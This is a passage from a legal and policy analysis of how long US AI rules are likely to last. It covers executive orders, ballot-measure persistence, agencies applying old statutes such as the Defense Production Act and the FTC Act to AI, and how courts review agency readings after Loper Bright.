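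The content of an order matters too. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders that moved, gave away or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of the others. Some of these orders have effects that a successor cannot reverse. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had passed on to local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but little changed, partly because the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment. An order that tells an agency to collect reports from AI developers has no similarly lasting effect. More worryingly, revoking a rule can also do permanent harm. If a security rule lapses for a year and someone steals a model's weights in that time, restoring the rule will not undo the theft.

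Close referendums come nearest to separating the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its original popularity. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote and one that wins 49.5% had nearly the same support, so luck explains much of the difference in outcome. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that voters had approved or rejected since 1900 by margins within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, many of which passed at a later attempt. Results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing measures.

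Freitas-Groff's findings are strong evidence that passing a policy matters for a very long time, but they fit poorly with policy feedback theory. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds once a measure was in force, or that measures built their own support. The best-fitting explanation was that people stopped thinking about the subject. Persistence was weaker for measures that drew heavy press coverage before the vote. It was also weaker for taxes and other policies that legislators can easily scale up or down, because the losing side often won a milder version later.

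Advocates who lose narrowly also try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) compared close local votes on land conservation and found that places where a measure narrowly failed later held, on average, about half a referendum more than places where one narrowly passed. AI safety rules draw heavy coverage and are easy to water down, so their advantage from passing is probably smaller than 40 points. Their supporters also cannot count on opponents losing interest.

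### Conditions for durability

Five questions follow from this research, and readers can ask them about any rule. The case studies support most of them better than the statistics do.

1. Who can see that the rule helps them? Patashnik and Weaver warn that a policy is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are thinly spread and its costs fall heavily on a few. Most safety rules fit that description. Legislators can give some people a more definite stake, for example by letting whistleblowers sue or by sending incident reports to the banks and hospitals that use the models. The referendum evidence suggests that an obscure rule can also last without defenders, but only if the companies paying for it lose interest, and frontier developers won't.

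2. Have companies built anything around the rule? Audit firms that depend on mandatory audits will defend them, and developers that have paid for secure facilities gain less from repeal. A duty to file a short report creates almost no investment. Investment can also work against a rule that arrives late. American electric utilities fought state clean energy laws harder once they realised that the laws threatened power plants they already owned.

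3. Can the agency do the work? Officials at Social Security protected the programme during the Second World War, before it had many pensioners to speak up for it, and later pressed Congress to expand it. Pierson considered the evidence on administrators the thinnest of all, and expected their skills to matter most where a policy requires intrusive and complex oversight. Testing frontier models clearly does. An agency that cannot run the tests will have to rely on the developers' own results, and will struggle to show that the rule achieves anything.

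4. When do the costs and benefits arrive? Early costs and late benefits hurt the Affordable Care Act. Delaying the costs, as politicians do with pension cuts, is less useful against a well-informed industry, which can spend the waiting period lobbying for changes. For a safety rule, it probably makes sense to begin with cheap duties whose results the public can see, such as publishing incident reports, and to set a short deadline for the expensive ones.

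5. Who voted for it, and did they agree on what it should do? Votes from both parties lower the risk of repeal. They help less if the parties reached agreement by leaving the hard questions open, since a later Congress will have to reopen the law to settle them. An executive order has no votes behind it, so the nearest test is whether a president from the other party would want to keep it.

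## Applying existing statutes to AI through agency action

An agency can apply an existing statute to AI without 60 votes in the Senate. The argument for this approach has four premises. Congress rarely updates its statutes, even after the facts behind them have changed. Many old statutes use broad words that cover things their drafters did not foresee. Agencies understand their subjects better than legislators or judges do. Agencies can also act within weeks or months. If all four premises hold, agencies should use the law they already have instead of waiting for a new law that may never pass.

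### How well the premises hold

Freeman and Spence (2014) made this argument about climate and electricity policy in *Old Statutes, New Problems*. Congress had passed no major environmental statute for nearly 25 years. Its two parties had each grown more uniform and moved further apart, so few bills could win a majority. Someone still had to decide how the Clean Air Act of 1970 applied to greenhouse gases, and Freeman and Spence preferred agencies to courts, partly because Congress had put the agencies in charge of the statute. They also found that agencies were more careful than critics expect. Officials weighed the likely reactions of judges, Congress and the president, and sometimes deliberately narrowed their own powers.

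The premise about Congress clearly holds for frontier models. Dickinson, who dislikes most technology regulation, supports the premise about broad language in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues that general legal principles already cover most of what AI does. For example, ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can handle such a case because liability depends on whether someone at fault published a false and damaging statement, and the law has never required a person to have composed the words. Self-driving cars are harder because sometimes nobody can find the error that caused a crash, but courts could hold the maker liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness and require the maker to disprove it.

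Dickinson's argument supports only part of this route, however. Dickinson defends courts that apply general rules but distrusts agencies nearly as much as legislatures, because regulated companies can capture both and neither can gather enough knowledge to write good detailed rules for a fast-moving technology. Courts also mostly act after the harm. A judge can award damages to a defamed mayor, but damages would achieve little once thieves had copied a model's weights.

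The claim about expertise depends on the agency. CAISI's staff test models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has traditionally not dealt with weapons. The claim about speed is true of letters, orders and guidance but much less true of rules, because notice and comment has become so slow and legally risky that, according to Dickinson, agencies increasingly avoid it.

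Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, distinguishes three kinds of problem to help decide which ones suit existing law. In an enforcement problem, the law already covers the conduct, but officials lack the staff or the will to act. In an interpretive problem, a statute's wording could cover the conduct, but officials have so far read it more narrowly. In a legislative problem, no existing statute helps, and only Congress can pass one that does. An AI-written phishing email raises an enforcement problem. Whether a cloned voice counts as an "artificial voice" is an interpretive problem. Requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model is a legislative problem, at least for domestic releases. People who want action will tend to call their problem interpretive, while their opponents will call it legislative.

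### Poor fit and old majorities

The Clean Air Act shows how badly an old statute can fit a new problem. Its permit rules apply to any source that emits more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds are sensible for soot, but sources emit far more carbon dioxide, so applying them to it would have required permits for millions of small sources, including schools and office buildings. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to at least 75,000 tons. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the agency could not rewrite a clear number in a statute.

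The exemption for published information in export rules is similarly ill-suited to AI, because it protects university research and free speech but also covers the published weights of dangerous models.

In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) raise a democratic objection to agencies using broad powers, decades after Congress granted them, for purposes that the earlier Congress never considered and the current one might reject. They propose that Congress renew regulatory statutes regularly, adding sunset clauses where it needs pressure to do so. Pierce (2020) agrees and extends the objection to powers that Congress gives to the president, such as those in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. This matters for AI because several of the statutes most useful for regulating frontier models give power to the president.

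The political scientist Joseph Postell replied in The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* that reinterpreting old laws might reduce the democratic problem. Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead had no right to govern the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years. On that view, an agency that reads a 1970 statute to suit present needs serves today's voters. Postell still thought renewal deserved serious attention, but he doubted that deadlines alone would make Congress deliberate, because party leaders control the agenda and committees have lost influence.

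Postell's reply works only if the agency's new reading matches what current voters want. An elected president gives some assurance of that, but only until the next one takes office. The reply therefore supports the legitimacy of reinterpretation but doesn't show that a new reading will last.

### What existing powers could secure

LawAI's 2024 memo ranked existing powers by how much they could contribute to a full tracking and licensing system. The top five were the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and the FTC Act.

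Besides the power to demand information, the Defense Production Act gives the president a way to help rival companies cooperate. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such agreements to share safety research, adopt common standards or even set a pace for larger training runs. The act's compulsory powers are less useful, because presidents have used them to increase production. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the act to get masks and ventilators made sooner. Using the compulsory powers to hold back a product would be a large departure.

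Export controls are the fastest tool. On 26 August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter that required licences, effective immediately, for selling certain chips to China and Russia. In October the department issued a broader rule, and Nvidia altered its chips to comply. Commerce restricted the altered chips in October 2023, with only a few days' notice. Officials can also apply these controls to weights that a developer keeps private, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department's June 2026 order to Anthropic also relied on export-control law.

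Closing the exemption for published models would raise a free-speech problem. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks restrictions on model weights might fare better in court, since weights instruct a computer and humans can't read them. Political change has been the more immediate obstacle to controlling weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

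**Emergency economic powers** come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency that originates largely abroad, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Executive Order 14110 used this power to have Commerce propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, because a foreign developer that could not import advanced chips could otherwise rent them. The government could also require developers to pass safety tests before selling to customers overseas. But the act would not reach an American company that trains a model at home and sells it to Americans. It also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

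Funding conditions could govern what American companies do internally. The president sets policy for federal purchasing, and courts have generally accepted conditions reasonably closely related to economical and efficient buying. An executive order could therefore probably require AI companies with federal contracts to test their models or admit auditors. A company could avoid these conditions by giving up its federal contracts, but officials could make that harder by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. Conditions on grants are legally weaker because Congress holds the power over spending.

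The **FTC Act** forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The commission has used this language to build a body of data-security law case by case. Most cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, and a few forced companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. The FTC could similarly argue that releasing a model without standard safety precautions is unfair. LawAI considered this a possible stopgap but relayed the view that the act would be an "awkward tool" against risks such as weapons development.

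The FTC's power to gather information looks more durable. Section 6(b) lets the commission demand answers from companies it has not accused of anything. In January 2024, under Democratic leadership, it used this power to question technology companies about their investments in AI developers. In September 2025, under Republican leadership, it used it again to question seven companies about chatbots that act as companions to children.

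Even together, these powers do not clearly let an agency require every developer to get a licence before training a model in the United States or releasing it there. Powers over foreign transactions, federal money and injuries to consumers each cover only some developers or some conduct, so an official would have to combine several untested legal theories to approximate a licensing system. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would examine each theory without deferring to the agency. LawAI also wanted new legislation on principle, because it thought that the executive branch should not, in the vast majority of cases, create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress.

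### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act, the first statute on the memo's list, has always had an end date. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The last long renewal expired on 30 September 2025, and the act lapsed for several weeks. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the annual defence bill extended it to 30 September 2026.

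The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap budget law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in early September. The act was therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

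Congress exempted the section on voluntary agreements from the expiry date, but not section 705, which grants the power to demand information. After a lapse, companies could therefore keep cooperating under an approved agreement, but a reporting duty would probably lose its legal basis.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. Under the bill, the president could use the act's powers to prioritise contracts and allocate goods only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August the Senate had no matching bill.

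This history is a fair test of the remedy Adler and Walker proposed, and the results are mixed. The deadline produced a serious bill that would narrow the president's power. But Congress has responded to each deadline since 2025 with a short extension, much as one would expect from Postell's doubts.

Presidents from both parties have found uses for the Defense Production Act. Biden spent its money on clean energy, and the Trump administration has spent it on fossil fuels, including a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". The act is likely to survive because it is useful to both parties, but an AI rule that depends on it is much less secure,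 since each president chooses what to use the act for.

### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to report large computing clusters, roughly those able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

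Commerce announced that by 29 January 2024 it had begun requesting the AI reports, but it published almost nothing about what it was asking for. Some history supported the critics. Commerce had last surveyed the American AI industry under section 705 of the Defense Production Act in 1994. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting company data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. No court ever ruled on the AI reports.

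On 11 September 2024, the department's export-control bureau published a proposed rule to make the duty permanent. Companies above the thresholds, or planning to cross them within six months, would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Comments closed on 11 October, just over three months before the change of president.

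President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in a new order, he directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new AI policy. Commerce never issued the final rule.

A final rule would have survived the revocation at first, but if Commerce had finished it after about mid-August 2024, when the Congressional Review Act's lookback period began, the new Republican majorities could have cancelled it under that Act. Commerce did not propose the rule until September. To avoid this risk, the department would have needed to finish within ten months of the original order, which is quick for a rule on an unfamiliar subject. Because a cancellation bars similar rules, the unfinished rule may have left a later president freer to act than a finished one would have, as long as Congress keeps section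 705 in force.

Freeman and Spence expected some agency policies that had survived in court to prove quite durable, because a deadlocked Congress cannot easily overturn them and companies adjust to them. The reporting duty never came before a court, and developers had no reason to defend it because it required only paperwork.

### The FTC's order against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for generating customer reviews. From a few words of input, the feature produced a detailed review with specifics the user had not supplied. On 25 September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint against Rytr alongside four other AI cases. The agency said that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature was likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

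The case matters mainly for its legal theory. The FTC argued that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive and that offering the feature was unfair, not that Rytr had lied to its own customers. A few months earlier, LawAI had suggested that the same theory might apply to an AI developer whose model criminals foreseeably misuse.

Rytr agreed in a settlement to stop selling any service for generating reviews. The FTC's three Democrats voted for the settlement and its two Republicans against it. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the law does not forbid a product merely because someone might use it to deceive. The order became final on 18 December 2024, and FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years.

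Ferguson became FTC chair in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its earlier orders and to seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the commission reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside, finding that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened innovation. The order had lasted about a year, and setting it aside required no lawsuit or vote in Congress.

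The FTC did not reverse every AI case from that September. In February 2025, under Chair Ferguson, it finalized its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. DoNotPay had misled its own customers, which commissioners from both parties regard as ordinary deception. In Wallach's terms, DoNotPay was a problem of enforcement, while Rytr was one of interpretation.

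The loss matters more for frontier safety than Rytr's size suggests. A future commission can revive the theory, since no court rejected it, but any developer the FTC accuses of enabling misuse can now quote the commission's own finding that such a complaint failed.

### AI voices in robocalls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously, with immediate effect, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use a cloned voice now generally need the recipient's prior consent, just as they do for a recorded message.

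The Telephone Consumer Protection Act fits AI-generated voices about as well as an old statute can. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", words that describe what the recipient hears regardless of the technology behind it. The FCC already enforced the act and did not need new thresholds, definitions or staff to rule that it covers these voices. Most judges would probably read the statute the same way. A later commission that wanted to reverse the ruling would have to explain why a cloned voice is not artificial.

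Under the 1991 act, people can sue over illegal calls for $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, and state attorneys general can sue too. The FCC still needed another statute for its best-known penalty in the New Hampshire case, a $6 million fine for caller ID falsification that it imposed in September 2024 on the political consultant behind the calls. The ruling also places no duty on the companies that build voice-cloning tools, because the 1991 act regulates phone calls.

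## What courts allow agencies to do after Loper Bright

Until June 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they thought it was wrong. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright*. Anyone planning an AI rule under existing law now has to predict how a judge will read words that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit as long as the factory's total emissions did not rise much. Environmental groups sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the agency's reading.

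The Court's method had two steps. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question, and if so, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge upheld the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists the assumptions behind this method: Congress leaves gaps for agencies to fill, agencies know their subjects better than judges do, and agencies are politically accountable for their choices.

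Agencies could also adopt a different reading later, because a court that upheld a reading at the second step had ruled only that it was reasonable. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2005 in *Brand X*, a case about cable internet.

### What the Court changed and what it kept

*Loper Bright* was a challenge to a rule that made herring boats pay for the government observers they carried. Six justices voted to overrule *Chevron*, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". In their view, every statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote of any other reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

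Justice Kagan replied in dissent that some statutes leave gaps where a judge can find no best meaning, and that filling them takes expertise and policy judgement. A duty to test AI models for "unacceptable" risk would leave such a gap, since no dictionary definition of the word specifies how much risk is too much.

The *Loper Bright* majority still lets judges give weight to an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) if they find it persuasive. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and how consistent it has been. Consistency will rarely help with AI, because an agency that first applies a 1950 statute to AI in the 2020s has no long record of reading the statute that way.

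Agencies have more freedom when Congress expressly gives them discretion. The Court said that a statute can let an agency define a term, fill in the details of a programme, or regulate within a flexible limit such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, but do not substitute their own choice. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard", a phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines. Congress could write a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities in the same way.

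The Court also preserved its earlier Chevron rulings that upheld "specific agency actions". Lower courts disagree about whether this protects only the particular rule or also the interpretation of the statute on which the rule was based.

### The dispute over how much changed

In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, an Arizona Law Review article, Desai (2025) expects judges to keep accepting most of what agencies do, because the ruling gave them no more technical expertise or time. Desai calls the decision an "expressive act", meaning that the justices were mainly stating a principle about who has the final word on law, and points out that the majority did not criticise any agency reading that courts had upheld under Chevron.

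Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, reject both this view and the opposite fear that agencies can no longer regulate. They think the Court changed how work is divided between judges and agencies. Under *Chevron*, an unclear word anywhere in a statute could give the agency discretion, but now a judge has to look at the sentence that gives the agency its power.

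Hickman and Wildermuth distinguish specific grants of rulemaking power from general ones. In a specific grant, Congress names the topic on which it wants rules, as when it told the health department to set criteria for certifying insurance plans. In a general or "housekeeping" grant, Congress lets an agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out an act. They propose that judges review rules issued under a specific grant only for sound reasoning, but decide for themselves what the statute means when an agency relies on a general grant. They would treat provisions that mix the two as specific.

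The Supreme Court has not adopted these categories, though all the examples it gave in *Loper Bright* were specific or mixed grants. The categories are also useful for assessing AI rules. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. That wording gives an AI reporting duty a fairly good chance in court, as long as a judge agrees that the reports serve the act's purposes. It gives no similar support for ordering a developer to stop training a model.

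### How often agencies win

The most thorough count of how often agencies won before *Loper Bright* is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017). It covers 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* deference and nearly 25 percentage points less often when they did not.

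Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Judges accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. The results varied enormously with how the judge approached the statute:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier ruling controlled the answer | 5 | 5 | 100% |
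| The court found the words clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The court found that Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of unclear words | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Critics dispute the line between clear and unclear words. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from a group that opposed *Chevron*, argues that *Loper Bright* requires no such sorting, because a judge looks for the best reading either way. Combining the clear and unclear cases seems reasonable, and it sharpens the contrast with cases in which judges found that the agency had discretion. Agencies won 31 of the 68 cases (46%) in which judges settled the meaning themselves, compared with 89% of those in which judges found discretion. *Skidmore* made little difference, as agencies won eight of the 15 cases in which judges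 used it.

Other counts conflict. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) found that lower courts struck down new rules almost 84% of the time in the six months after the decision. *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, an Ohio State University study of 173 cases, found that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5% after the decision. In January 2026, a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had mostly sided with agencies (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*).

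The findings conflict partly because they cover different kinds of cases. The Ohio State sample includes 45 cases from the Board of Immigration Appeals, which decides individual immigration cases, while Craig's figure concerns new rules. A challenge to an AI safety rule would look much more like Craig's cases. But the six months Craig studied were unusual, since challengers probably started with the weakest rules and the friendliest courts.

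Win rates are also an unreliable guide to what a legal doctrine does, because people choose which rules to challenge and agencies choose which rules to write. *Deference Realities (2026)* explores this problem with a dataset of about 500,000 published cases. In a 2014 survey of officials who draft rules, 83% agreed at least somewhat that they would read statutes less aggressively if Chevron did not apply. Win rates leave out the rules they would then decide not to write. *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron* (Orr, Trinh and Yin, 2026) found that the Food and Drug Administration won about as often before Chevron as after it.

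Agencies have probably lost some of their advantage in court, most of all for new rules issued without an explicit grant of power from Congress.

### The major questions doctrine

Judges are particularly wary of agencies that claim very large powers. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic or political significance. Hickman and Wildermuth trace the idea to cases from 1980 and 1994. In 2000 the Supreme Court used it to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco.

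The version most relevant to AI comes from *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (UARG), the 2014 case about greenhouse gas permits. Besides objecting to the agency's rewriting of a clear statutory number, the justices said they were sceptical when an agency claimed to find an "unheralded power" over much of the economy in "a long-extant statute". Applying an old statute to a new problem such as AI invites that scepticism.

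In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied this reasoning to a 2015 EPA plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean cleaner equipment or better operation at each plant, but the 2015 limits assumed power companies would shift generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court ruled that Congress had not clearly allowed this. It considered how the agency had used the power before, how much the change mattered, and how clearly Congress had spoken.

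The justices disagree about the doctrine's basis. Justice Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional power, so an agency's reading of a statute fails without a clear statement from Congress, even if the reading is plausible. Justice Barrett treats it as common sense about how people give instructions, since someone who delegates an important decision usually says so. Her version leaves more room for context, which could help an agency whose new rule is close to its past work.

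An AI licensing system built on the Defense Production Act would do badly under either version. Presidents have mostly used the act's compulsory powers to increase production, the act's text concerns the supply of scarce goods, and the stakes of a licensing system are very large. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices is much safer because the commission had policed artificial voices in phone calls for decades. The June 2026 order to Anthropic falls somewhere between the two.

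Congress can also limit challenges based on the major questions doctrine. In November 2026 the Supreme Court let the Homeland Security Secretary keep waiving environmental laws under a 1996 immigration statute. According to a case digest by Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues (2026), the justices thought the trial court probably had no power to hear a free-standing major questions claim, because the statute restricts which challenges courts may hear.

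### Later Supreme Court decisions

An old statute can still cover new technology. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 7–2, a federal rule covering kits that people assemble at home into untraceable guns. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that a person can readily convert into working guns, and some kits take only minutes to finish. The Court did not decide whether every kit qualified. An agency might likewise apply an old statute first to the AI systems that most clearly fit its wording.

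Congress can also still delegate broadly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), challengers objected to a fund that collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its taxing power by letting the FCC decide how much to collect. Six justices rejected that argument because the statute gave the commission enough guidance. A statute that told an agency what to consider when setting AI testing standards would probably survive the same challenge.

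Two other rulings expose agencies' interpretations of statutes to more lawsuits. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Court held that the six-year period for challenging a rule starts when the rule first injures the person suing. The challenger was a truck stop that opened in 2018 and objected to a 2011 rule on debit card fees. An AI start-up founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (June 2025) involved the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on which the FCC based its ruling on AI voices. Lower courts had thought the commission's reading of the act bound them in private lawsuits, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that trial judges must interpret the act themselves. A company sued over cloned-voice calls can therefore argue that the FCC got the law wrong, though it would probably lose because the act's wording fits such calls well.

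In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had used the act to impose them worldwide. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The president can still block or restrict foreign transactions under the act, so identity checks on foreign cloud customers remain plausible. A fee on those customers would be much harder to defend.

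*Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) concerns the president's power to remove agency leaders. Congress had allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court struck down that protection by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reads the decision as applying generally to multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. A new president can therefore replace a commission's majority immediately, and its AI policies can change just as quickly. Congress also cannot make a new AI regulator more durable by giving its commissioners the same protection.

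### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC's power to make them depends on which 1996 definition broadband fits. The commission can regulate providers heavily, as it does phone companies, if broadband is a "telecommunications service", but it can do very little if broadband is an "information service".

For almost 20 years the FCC treated internet access as an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that classification for cable internet in *Brand X* but called the statute ambiguous, which left the commission free to change its interpretation. The commission tried to impose net neutrality rules in 2010 without reclassifying broadband, and lost in court. In 2015, under President Obama, it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. In late 2017, under President Trump, it switched back. An appeals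 court in Washington upheld both reclassifications under Chevron, although they gave the same words opposite meanings.

The FCC reclassified broadband again in April 2024, two months before *Loper Bright*. Industry groups sued, and a judicial panel assigned the cases to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. That August the court suspended the order, saying that net neutrality was probably a major question. Chief Judge Sutton wrote separately that the older reading had been in force for all but three of the previous 28 years.

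The final ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185*, came on 2 January 2025. The judges focused on the definition of an information service, which includes the "offering of a capability" for acquiring and using information. They reasoned that broadband is an information service because providers offer users that capability by connecting them to websites. The judges did not think *Brand X* bound them, because it had upheld a different order. They also saw no need to decide the major questions issue. They wrote that by applying *Loper Bright*, "we can end the FCC's vacillations".

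Public interest groups chose not to appeal the Sixth Circuit's net neutrality ruling to the Supreme Court, partly because an appeal risked a precedent that could block future FCC rules, according to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025). Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of the groups, said the ruling conflicted with decisions in two other circuits and that the groups expected to take the issue to the Supreme Court in a later case (Broadband Breakfast, *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now*, 2025).

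The ruling also moved regulation to the states. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that an agency without power over a subject generally cannot override state law on it, so the net neutrality laws in California, Washington and New York could still apply. An AI company that persuades a court that no federal agency can regulate it may similarly face regulation by several states.

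### Harder to adopt and harder to reverse

As net neutrality suggests, *Loper Bright* makes it harder for an agency to adopt a new reading of a statute. But a reading that a court accepts as the best one should also be harder to reverse, because a later administration cannot call a different reading best. The Congressional Research Service makes this argument in a 2024 report, with an exception for statutes that give the agency discretion.

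The appeals court in Washington had upheld an energy regulator's reading of a power statute as reasonable under *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, the court reconsidered the case and upheld the same reading as the best one, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025). The second ruling gave the reading firmer legal support and would make it harder for the regulator's later leaders to abandon.

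This protection is limited for AI because a reading of a statute gets it only if someone sues and a court rules on the meaning. No court ever ruled on the AI reporting duty under Order 14110 or the FTC's theory against Rytr, and later officials dropped both without difficulty. An appeals court's ruling also binds only its own region, and Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* predicts more conflicts between circuits now that each circuit must decide the best reading for itself.

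An agency's win in court may not last. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit accepted a broad FCC reading of the law that let the commission require phone companies to report data breaches. In July 2026 the full court agreed to rehear the case, according to an updated version of Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Telecom Carrier Data Breach Order Upheld* (2025). Even after courts settle what a law means, an agency may choose not to enforce it.

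The gain in stability may be small, because net neutrality was not typical. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack found that agencies rarely reversed their reading of a statute once a court had upheld it under Chevron, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*.

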